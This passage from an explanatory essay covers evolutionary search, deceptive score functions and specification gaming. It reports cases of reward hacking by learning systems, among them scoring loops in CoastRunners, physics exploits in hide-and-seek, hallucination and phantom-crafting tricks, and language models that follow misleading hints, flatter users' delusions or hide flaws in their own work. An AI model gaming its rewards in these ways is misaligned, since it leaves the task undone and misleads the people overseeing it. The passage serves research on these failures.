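A gap in the score changes the result completely. In the jump function, which *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) analyses, the score rises with the number of 1s, collapses just before the end, and is highest for the complete string. With a gap of five, the algorithm climbs to 95 ones and then rejects every string with 96 to 99. It has to flip all five remaining 0s in one mutation and leave the other 95 bits alone, which has a probability of

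(1/100)⁵ × (99/100)⁹⁵ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹

The problem is harder still if every string except the complete one scores zero. Partial progress then doesn't raise the score, so the algorithm does no better than random guessing, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average.

| What the score rewards | Expected evaluations | Time at 1,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit | about 1,250 | about a second |
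| Every correct bit, with a gap of five before the end | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | about ten months |
| Only the complete string | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Each extra bit in a gap makes it take about 100 times as long to cross, so there is quite a sharp limit on the gaps a search can cross. Hausknecht and colleagues allowed 15,000 games per Atari search. With that many evaluations, the one-parent algorithm would cross a two-bit gap in about 43 per cent of attempts and a three-bit gap in about 0.6 per cent.

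Keeping more parents does not help much if mutation is the only source of change. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), standard mutation-only algorithms need at least on the order of nᵏ evaluations to cross a gap of k, whatever the population size. Recombination can do better. Two parents with 95 ones that are missing different bits differ in ten places. If a child takes each of these bits from a random parent, it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. But members of a population tend to be closely related and missing the same bits. The best result the paper cites for a classic algorithm with ordinary settings saves only a factor of n.

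### Simpler tasks as stepping stones

A score can reward partial success even when a task has no obvious halfway point. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much this matters in Avida, the platform that rewards self-copying programs for solving tasks. The hardest task, EQU, was to compare two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they matched. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. With 26 possible instructions at each position, the chance of producing that program at random is about 1 in 10²⁷.

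Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but solved no tasks. When programs earned rewards for a task called EQU and for eight simpler tasks, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tested about 21 million programs on average, compared with 12 million in the original populations. The success rate without rewards for simpler tasks could still be a few per cent, but it was clearly far below the original 46 per cent.

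No particular simpler task was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues withheld the rewards for one or two simpler tasks at a time, testing 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. In one population that they traced mutation by mutation, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler tasks. The rewards for those tasks had preserved instructions that could be reused for EQU.

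Some of the steps toward EQU were harmful. In the population the researchers traced, the mutation just before EQU disabled a simple task and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next mutation in their line of descent produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Five of the 23 successful populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it.

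Program instructions work together, so a mutation that breaks one task may prepare the code for another. The one-parent algorithm discards a worse copy immediately, so it would have needed the harmful mutation and the one that builds on it at the same time. In Avida, a program with a harmful mutation still copies itself, only more slowly. Its offspring take over neighbouring positions at random, without having to outscore the programs there, so its line can survive long enough to mutate again.

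An evolved game player faces the same problem when a game gives points only for finishing a long level. If the player gets no points for opening a door, finding a key or avoiding a guard, selection can't preserve these skills while the rest of the solution evolves.

### When better scores lead the wrong way

A score can also be worse than no guidance. Suppose each correct bit lowered the score until all 100 were correct. The one-parent algorithm would first make every bit wrong, and would then have to flip them all at once, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ on each attempt. Random guessing would be far faster. Researchers call a score deceptive when improving it leads the search away from the best solution.

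Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception with a simulated robot in a maze. The obvious score was how close the robot finished to the goal, but some dead ends came very close to the goal while the real route first led away from it. They evolved the robot's neural network with NEAT, one of the algorithms from the Atari experiments. In some runs they replaced the score with a measure of novelty:

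novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. A robot that ends somewhere new scores higher than one that ends in a familiar dead end, even if it is further from the goal. Selection ignores the goal, but the experimenters stop the search when a robot reaches it. They ran each kind of search 40 times, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

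| What selection rewarded | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random numbers | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, scoring candidates by their closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. The algorithm, network encoding and settings were the same in every case, so the score must have caused the failure.

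Novelty search also did better than selection for distance at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, the kind of task in which Karl Sims had found falling towers. Robots selected for novelty walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for those selected for distance. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search soon stops rewarding any particular way of falling, so a robot eventually has to stay upright to do something different.

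Novelty search depends on having a limited number of interesting behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could always reach a new place by wandering further outside. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. The measure of behaviour also matters. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the original hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal as identical.

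Later work found further limits to novelty search. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) explains that it can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that the search can cycle back to old behaviours if its archive is too small. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search succeeded in 50, 23 and 14 runs on three increasingly hard mazes, so it does not always succeed even in its standard test. A search guided by the usual score failed in every run on the second maze.

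Other remedies keep the goal. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that evolution can solve deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity. MAP-Elites uses both the score and the variety of behaviours. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites beats a standard evolutionary algorithm on two classes of problem because good solutions of one type can be stepping stones to another. However, Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dominated Novelty Search* that the MAP-Elites grid works badly when the range of behaviours is unbounded or has many dimensions.

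A search for novelty can find exploits as well as good play. The blinking cubes in Q\*bert would count as new behaviour under any measure that included the screen, and the search would save the player that triggered them even if the bug had given it no points.

### What a total score can teach

While these experiments each tested particular tasks, Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which kinds of function evolution can acquire at all with realistic resources. In his model, an organism has to respond correctly to n conditions, each on or off. Its performance is the number of correct responses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

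Evolution can use only an estimate of this average, based on a polynomial number of experiences, and can compare only a polynomial number of mutants per generation. A polynomial number grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. A class of functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation and selection can get arbitrarily close to every function in the class, from any starting point, in a polynomial number of generations.

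Valiant proved that one class, the monotone conjunctions, is evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. A monotone conjunction is a rule such as "respond when conditions 1 and 4 are both on". Another class, the parity functions, is not evolvable. A parity function depends on whether an odd or even number of the relevant conditions are on. A small example shows the difference:

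| Conditions the organism uses | Score if the target is "1 and 4 are both on" | Score if the target is "exactly one of 1 and 4 is on" |
|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each discovery raises the score in the middle column, but in the last column an organism that has found only one of the two relevant conditions scores no higher than one that has found neither. With 100 conditions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, and every wrong parity rule scores zero, so finding the right rule is like searching for one unmarked string.

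Other kinds of rule have the same problem. For any yes-or-no rule, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to 1, so at most 100 of the more than 10³⁰ parity functions can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it. An organism's score would almost never contain any information about the target.

Parity is easy to learn from individual cases. Each case gives one equation about which conditions matter, and slightly more than 100 cases are usually enough to work out which of the 100 conditions do. An evolutionary algorithm can't do this because the total score doesn't show which responses were right.

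In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's model if and only if a learner can learn it from correlational statistical queries alone. In each query, the learner proposes a function and receives its approximate correlation with the target, without ever seeing an example. The proof turns the learner into a specially designed mutation scheme, so it does not show that ordinary random mutation would succeed.

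What an algorithm can evolve also depends on how its answers are scored. Feldman later proved that if the score counts only right and wrong answers, no single scheme can evolve even conjunctions under every distribution of conditions. If answers can take intermediate values and larger errors are penalized more heavily, a simple mutation scheme can evolve conjunctions under any distribution.

These theorems apply to whole classes of unknown targets. They imply that a player cannot efficiently discover an arbitrary parity rule from its total score. For example, a game with a hundred switches might pay out only when an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. The theorems do not prove that an evolved player will fail at a particular game, because its encoding might happen to make the right rule easy to find. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who built a genetic algorithm to simulate Valiant's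 model, describe the framework as largely untested by experiment.

### Climbs that take too long

A search can also fail without getting stuck. Suppose a genome has three bits and the eight genomes have these scores:

| Genome | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each genome differs from the next by one bit, so a search that accepts any improvement can visit all eight three-bit genomes before it reaches the top. With a hundred bits, a path of this kind would have 2¹⁰⁰ genomes. But 000 also differs from 100, the fittest genome, by one bit, so a search that starts at 000 and always moves to the best neighbour reaches the top in one step.

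Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, argues that on harder landscapes evolution may be unable to reach any local peak in a feasible time, so it can keep improving indefinitely even though the number of genomes is finite. In the general case, the argument relies on the widely believed but unproved assumption that no fast algorithm can find a local peak on every landscape.

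Even simple landscapes can take exponentially long to climb. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built one from a chain of eight-bit groups in which each bit interacts with only a few others. From one particular starting genome, every path that changes one bit at a time and always moves uphill is exponentially long. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. Algorithms that make direct use of the chain structure find the best genome quickly.

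If the bits do not interact, no climb on 100 bits takes more than 100 steps. If their interactions form a tree, the limit is 5,050. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) shows that connecting one extra variable can be enough to lose such a guarantee. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) looks for conditions under which simple uphill searches reach a peak efficiently.

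Most evolutionary algorithms are less restricted than the searches in these proofs, because they can flip several bits at once or keep a worse candidate for a while. They may still be too slow to reach the target. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) modelled evolving populations in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* and found that adaptation can take exponentially long even when the score rises towards the target over a wide area.

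If a game player's score is still rising slowly at the end of a run, the best strategy is therefore not necessarily near. The slow rise also doesn't show that the game has an exponentially long climb, because nobody has established how common landscapes with such climbs are in games. Kaznatcheev calls their frequency in nature an open empirical question.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. According to the theorem, all search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice find equally good scores after the same number of evaluations, when averaged over every possible score function.

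A case with four candidates shows why. If each candidate can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible score functions. A search that tests any two candidates finds at least one score of 1 in 12 of the 16 cases. Using the first score to choose the second candidate doesn't help, because across the 16 functions one candidate's score doesn't help predict the others.

The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible table of scores, and most tables for long genomes have no pattern. In a real game, a player that presses a button one frame later often gets a similar score, and evolution can use that similarity. The theorem therefore does not rule out evolution doing better than random search on Atari games, but it implies that any advantage must come from a match between the way evolution changes genomes and the way the game awards points. It also implies that no algorithm can be best at finding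 exploits in every conceivable game.

Lehre gives an example of a score that misleads the search. Points lie on a hidden ring, and the task is to select as many as possible without selecting two neighbours. The score is the number of points selected, plus a large bonus if no two are neighbours. A random selection almost always includes neighbours, so adding points raises the score and leads the search towards selecting every point, far from any valid solution. Lehre proved that the one-parent algorithm needs exponential time on average.

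The AI agent designed a different algorithm that receives the same kind of score but tests two points at a time to reveal the structure of the problem. If the bonus is missing, the two points are neighbours, so the algorithm can trace the ring step by step and then select every other point. The agent also proved that this takes on the order of n² evaluations, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof.

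### How a nearby exploit blocks a better strategy

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the intended result. An exploit that requires fewer changes than the intended strategy usually appears first and can then make the intended strategy much harder to reach.

Suppose a simulated robot's genome has 100 bits. The first bit turns an exploit on or off. When the exploit is on, the robot scores 20 regardless of its other bits. When it is off, the robot tries to walk and scores one point for each of the other 99 bits that is correct before the first mistake, so a perfect walk scores 99. If the exploit did not exist, the one-parent algorithm would find a perfect walk in about 8,500 evaluations.

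Half of all random starting genomes already have the exploit on. In the other half, one mutation in 100 turns it on, and the algorithm keeps the mutated copy unless the robot already scores more than 20 by walking. Only about one run in 1,200 reaches that score before the exploit turns on. In all other runs, the exploit determines the score and the 99 walking bits no longer affect it, so mutations scramble them.

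To get back to walking, a copy must turn the exploit off and also have the first 20 walking bits correct by chance. The probability is

(1/100) × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 100 million

The exploit has raised the score that a beginning walker must beat, although walking is no harder than before and the encoding and mutations are unchanged. Early stages of walking used to earn a reward, but now they all score lower than the exploit, so the algorithm can no longer reach walking through a series of small improvements.

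Sims's falling towers probably had a similar effect, because a creature that had just begun to move its joints had to compete with towers that already travelled several metres.

Quality-diversity search can stop an exploit from displacing the intended strategy, but only if the chosen features separate the two. If MAP-Elites used height as a feature, short creatures would not have to compete with towers. If weight were the only feature, a tower could replace a slow walker of the same weight, and the search would lose its starting point for walking.

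## Whether other learning algorithms find the same exploits

Other learning algorithms have found exploits similar to many of the evolved ones. Krakovna's list includes one, from work David Ha published in 2018, that resembles Sims's falling towers. Ha let a simulated walker change the proportions of its body while it learned to move, and one walker ended up with extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward. Ha called the method reinforcement learning, but it added noise to the parameters and scored whole trials, much as an evolution strategy does, so the case is weak evidence that very different algorithms find the same exploits.

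Sumeet Batra and colleagues saw an exploit similar to that of the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. They were training a simulated humanoid in a standard test that normally ends a trial as soon as the torso drops below a set height. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team removed this rule to see which gaits would appear. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor.

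Batra's algorithm combined reinforcement learning with quality-diversity search. It classified gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, the same measure the six-legged robot's designers had used. A search for gaits with every combination of foot contacts includes a search for one in which no foot touches the ground, so the shared measure may explain the resemblance.

The scoring loops are better evidence. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Like the evolved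 Krull player, it had found a reward that the game kept renewing. Reinforcement learning agents in StarCraft II that earned points for damaging enemy shields similarly let the shields recharge and then damaged them again.

Reinforcement learning also exploits faults in physics simulators. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment used it to train two teams of agents in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the arena, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the arena's outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

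These pairs show that a learning algorithm doesn't need populations or genomes to find such exploits. LOLA and M-FOS, which rediscovered tit for tat and extortion, also suggest this. The pairs can't show how often two algorithms would find the same exploit in the same game.

### What a delayed reward is worth

Algorithms can still differ in which exploits they reach, partly because they value the same events differently. An evolution strategy usually receives only the total score of an episode, meaning one complete game or trial. A typical reinforcement learner instead tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

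r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and the discount γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a prize of 1,000 points that is 1,000 steps away is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04 points. The agent may still pursue the prize if no other reward is available, but a single point now is worth more.

Discounting can make a scoring loop more attractive. Suppose a race lasts up to 1,000 steps. Circling earns one point every ten steps, while finishing earns 200 points at step 500 and ends the race.

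| Strategy | Total score | Discounted value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Circle for the whole race | 100 | 9.5 |
| Finish | 200 | 1.3 |

An evolution strategy would favour finishing if some of its noisy copies managed to finish, whereas the reinforcement learner would favour circling even if it could finish. The CoastRunners exploit did not depend on this difference. Circling in the lagoon earned more points than finishing normally could, so evolution would presumably have favoured circling too.

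Many reinforcement learning algorithms also clip rewards, often to between −1 and 1. Fifty targets worth 10 points each then count for 50 in total, while one prize worth 5,000 counts for 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that ranking whole games, as their evolution strategy did, allows more long-term foresight without carefully tuning a discount factor. Ranking also discards information, since a copy that leads by a million points gets the same weight as one that leads by ten.

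### Episodes that end too early

The rule for ending an episode can prevent an algorithm from finding a strategy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a lost life so that their players could learn strategies spanning several lives. Their Q\*bert player needed this to learn to jump off the pyramid and lure an enemy after it, because it earned a new life only after losing one. Reinforcement learning researchers have often ended training episodes at the first lost life, which teaches an agent to avoid dying. Under that rule, the jump would end the episode, and the agent would get no reward for anything that came after.

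The height limit in the humanoid task has a similar effect. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for wasted effort count against the earlier good steps. Ending the trial at the fall makes those steps easier to reinforce and saves computing time, but also rules out any gait that keeps the torso low.

Neither rule is part of the learning algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm that scored Q\*bert players on a single life would also fail to find the lure, and a reinforcement learner with a discount close to 1 could value distant rewards. Some differences between published results may therefore come from the two research communities' different habits.

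### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

A deeper difference is that some algorithms explore by randomly varying actions, while others randomly vary a network's weights. Suppose a game has two buttons, and the best opening is to hold one of them for 30 steps. An untrained agent that chooses a button at random at every step has about one chance in a billion of doing so. A network with random weights may press the same button whatever its input, so a search over weights can find this opening almost immediately. The early Centipede player that held one action for a whole game used this kind of strategy.

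Adding noise to an agent's actions works better than adding it to the weights when a single unusual move matters. The agent can follow a good policy, try a different action once, and learn from the rewards that follow. An evolution strategy has to find weights that change the agent's response in that one situation without making its responses elsewhere worse.

Adding noise to the weights also changes which strategies score well, because an evolution strategy optimises the average score of many slightly different networks. In a 2018 experiment cited by Qiu and colleagues, Joel Lehman and others trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights in two ways. Networks trained with an evolution strategy withstood random changes to their weights better than networks trained with a method that optimised a single set of weights.

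Suppose ordinary play scores 1, while an exploit scores 10 if the noise moves each of k particular weights by less than one standard deviation, and 0 otherwise. Each weight has a 68.3 per cent chance of staying within that range, so the exploit's average score is 10 × 0.683ᵏ. With three such weights the average is about 3.2, which beats ordinary play, but with ten it falls to about 0.2. An evolution strategy should therefore tend to pass over exploits that need precise weights, but this gives no protection against exploits that tolerate larger changes.

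### Comparisons on Atari games

Early comparisons found that neither evolutionary algorithms nor reinforcement learning was better overall. Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy beat A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28. In the same year, Felipe Such and colleagues trained networks of about four million weights with a simple genetic algorithm that used only mutation. In their tests, random search, which generates networks at random and keeps the best, outscored well-known learning algorithms on some games. In those games, respectable strategies must be common enough among random networks that a search can find one without using the score to decide which networks to try.

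Results can also vary widely between runs of the same algorithm. Salimans and colleagues reported a Q\*bert score of 147.5 after an hour of training. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm with help from one of its designers, three one-hour runs averaged 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250. An exploit that one run misses may therefore still be found by another.

These experiments all compared scores rather than counting exploits, and a high score in a game such as Q\*bert may come from good play or from a bug.

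### Exploits that depended on what the learner already knew

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, one exploit appeared only after researchers gave a reinforcement learner better guidance. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and earlier learning methods had often failed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress to train a second model that supplied extra rewards. Their agent succeeded in 40 per cent of games, but it never went down to the Oracle's level. It stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mould and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. Monsters then appeared to change at every step, until one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. The success check used only what was on the screen, so this counted as reaching the Oracle.

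Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms tested on this task had not found the trick, and they suspected that their rewards had led the agent to explore more deeply. This is plausible, because killing and eating the mould brings the agent no closer to the Oracle by any ordinary measure, so a learner rewarded only at the end would be unlikely to repeat it. But nobody isolated the step that made the difference, so an older method might also have found the trick in a lucky run.

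Prior knowledge worked differently in Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that first learned to imitate people in online videos and then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item on the way. The reinforcement learning took about six days and 1.4 million episodes. Even without a bug, the rewards could mislead the agent. For instance, the quickest way to collect cobblestone was to dig straight down and abandon the crafting table it would need for the next tool.

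The agent also found a bug. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The player cannot use it, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from the general imitation model learned this "phantom crafting", so it never had a real table to make a pickaxe with.

An agent that started from a model given extra training on the first minutes of play did not get stuck this way. The researchers thought it could already carry out the basic crafting steps well enough to go on to more valuable items. Once an agent can earn those later rewards, the phantom table loses it more reward than it gains. The game, the bug and the reward function were the same in both cases, so the starting policy determined whether the exploit blocked further progress.

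### Do evolution strategies game rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning when used to train language models. They compared their evolution strategy with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely.

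Researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and an evolution strategy to train a seven-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how closely a response's length matched that of the shortest correct answer. For a question whose shortest answer was "Red", any three characters earned the full reward. The model trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. It stopped when the researchers increased a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The model trained with the evolution strategy still answered in words, without any such penalty.

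| Method | Penalty weight | Average reward | Drift in behaviour | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

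The averages leave out the models that produced symbols. Each row describes four runs, so the evolution strategy avoided the exploit in all eight of its runs. If its true rate of reward hacking were 30 per cent, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of avoiding the exploit in eight runs.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, few slight variations of a narrow exploit score well, so it does badly when the score is averaged over noisy copies. Second, GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that raises the score. If each of 100 choices has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such a symbol, about one response in 100 will contain one, and GRPO will then make that symbol more common.

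The second explanation may depend more on the settings than on evolution. Qiu and colleagues made their noisy copies always choose the most likely next word, so an unlikely symbol could appear only if the noise had made it the most likely choice. An evolution strategy whose copies chose words at random would produce such symbols more often. Qiu and colleagues describe their broader explanation of why the two methods differ as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

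The 2026 follow-ups tested other parts of their work. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy on two small models and four sets of reasoning problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both teams used Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

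| Percentage of Countdown problems solved | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the teams report nearly the same results for the evolution strategy but very different results for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the gap. Such differences could also affect the claim about reward hacking, because GRPO's behaviour on short answers changed with a single setting. Abdi and colleagues did not test reward hacking, so that claim still depends on one reward and one model.

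Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy made a model worse at things it could already do. As the model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10 per cent from its best level, while the accuracy of a model trained with GRPO stayed stable. They attributed the drop to the size of the evolution strategy's changes to the weights, which were about a thousand times larger than GRPO's.

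Ba, Zheng and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Their evolved models moved more than 40 times as far from the starting weights as their GRPO models, yet generally kept their other skills. Undoing most of the smaller weight changes hardly affected performance, so much of the movement seems to have been harmless drift. Ba and colleagues think the earlier result reflects overfitting to a training set of only 200 examples. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also compares the two methods and finds that they can reach similar accuracy through quite different changes to the weights.

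### Does reinforcement learning add new strategies?

A related dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything that it could not already do. The evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model, the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training then raises the first success rate to 95 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent.

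| Average over the two problems | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26% | 48% |
| 128 attempts | 96% | 56% |

Training has nearly doubled the model's accuracy but almost eliminated its ability to solve the second problem. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal, with base models overtaking their trained versions when both were allowed enough attempts. One interpretation is that reinforcement learning only makes a model favour strategies it already had.

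In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) saw the same reversal in three models trained on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, but not in the versions they trained with an evolution strategy. The evolution strategy typically did better than reinforcement learning once a model had more than two attempts. Several of these researchers also worked on the 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues, so it is useful to have separate results from Ba and colleagues, who trained three models on school mathematics and averaged their results over six tests.

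| Model and method | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 42.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, evolution strategy | 41.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3B, base | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3B, GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3B, evolution strategy | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 7B, base | 60.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 7B, evolution strategy | 59.6 | 83.1 |

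GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and test, though the differences were small. On the largest model, the evolution strategy gained only 0.1 points with 32 attempts and lost half a point with one, so it mostly preserved the base model's range rather than extending it.

A falling pass@k shows that training has made some solutions rarer, but the model may also have gained new ones. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that models trained with much longer reinforcement learning solved tasks that the base model had failed in every attempt. Outside language models, there is little doubt that training can add new strategies. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered standard human openings during 40 days of training and then replaced some of them with its own.

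Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to have a strategy. A language model that chooses its words at random gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so in a strict sense the base model already has almost every strategy. A more practical standard is whether the strategy would appear within a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning adds a strategy when it raises the strategy's chance of appearing from one in a trillion to one in ten.

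*Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) compares methods on 50 hard examples, using the same model, tools and number of attempts for each method. Reinforcement learning solved 16, and a method that adds noise to the model's parameters solved 23. With so few examples, a gap of seven could be due to chance.

### Searching for loopholes on the same budget

Two experiments from 2026 compare reinforcement learning more directly with evolutionary search on tasks with loopholes. In both, the evolutionary search uses a language model to write variations of text, so neither experiment tests evolution strategies that change a model's weights.

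In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) set up three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The first gave hints pointing to wrong answers on half of its multiple-choice questions and rewarded the model for following them. The second rewarded it for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. The third discouraged it from admitting flaws in its own work. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning. They left another copy unchanged and used an evolutionary method to improve its written instructions.

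Reinforcement learning and rewriting the model's instructions both learned all three exploits. Reinforcement learning tended to reach higher rewards, and in two of the tasks no set of instructions fully matched it, but it needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. The language models that rewrote the instructions seemed to avoid proposing cheats, and they found more effective exploits when the researchers explicitly asked them to exploit the reward. Random mutation has no such bias, so this limit on which exploits the search could find came from the models that proposed the changes.

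Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, gave each method the same number of attempts. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, such as airline ticket conditions, as they stood before regulators or companies closed known loopholes. A language model proposed plans, and a simulator scored the results. The researchers also used invented rules with planted loopholes, set in realistic institutions or fictional worlds. The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found.

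| Method | Real rules | Invented, realistic | Invented, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| One large batch of independent attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |

Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can keep exploring after each loophole closes because it changes the model's weights, and that the other methods cannot match this. The results on real rules support their argument, but those on fictional rules with planted loopholes do not. There, prompting the unchanged model many times found the most loopholes, which suggests that many of them were easy to find without further training.

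The training tasks mattered as well. A model trained only on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented rules, at least at its best stage of training. That would put reinforcement learning ahead in all three columns, although choosing the best stage afterwards inflates the result.

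## Evolution with a language model proposing the changes

Biddulph and Carroll, and Liu and colleagues, each tested searches in which a language model writes the new candidates. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems of this kind, evolve computer programs. The model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a changed version. An evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs the new program and scores it. High-scoring programs go back to the model for more editing, and the loop repeats thousands or millions of times. GenProg used a similar loop to repair software, but it could not write new code.

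### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

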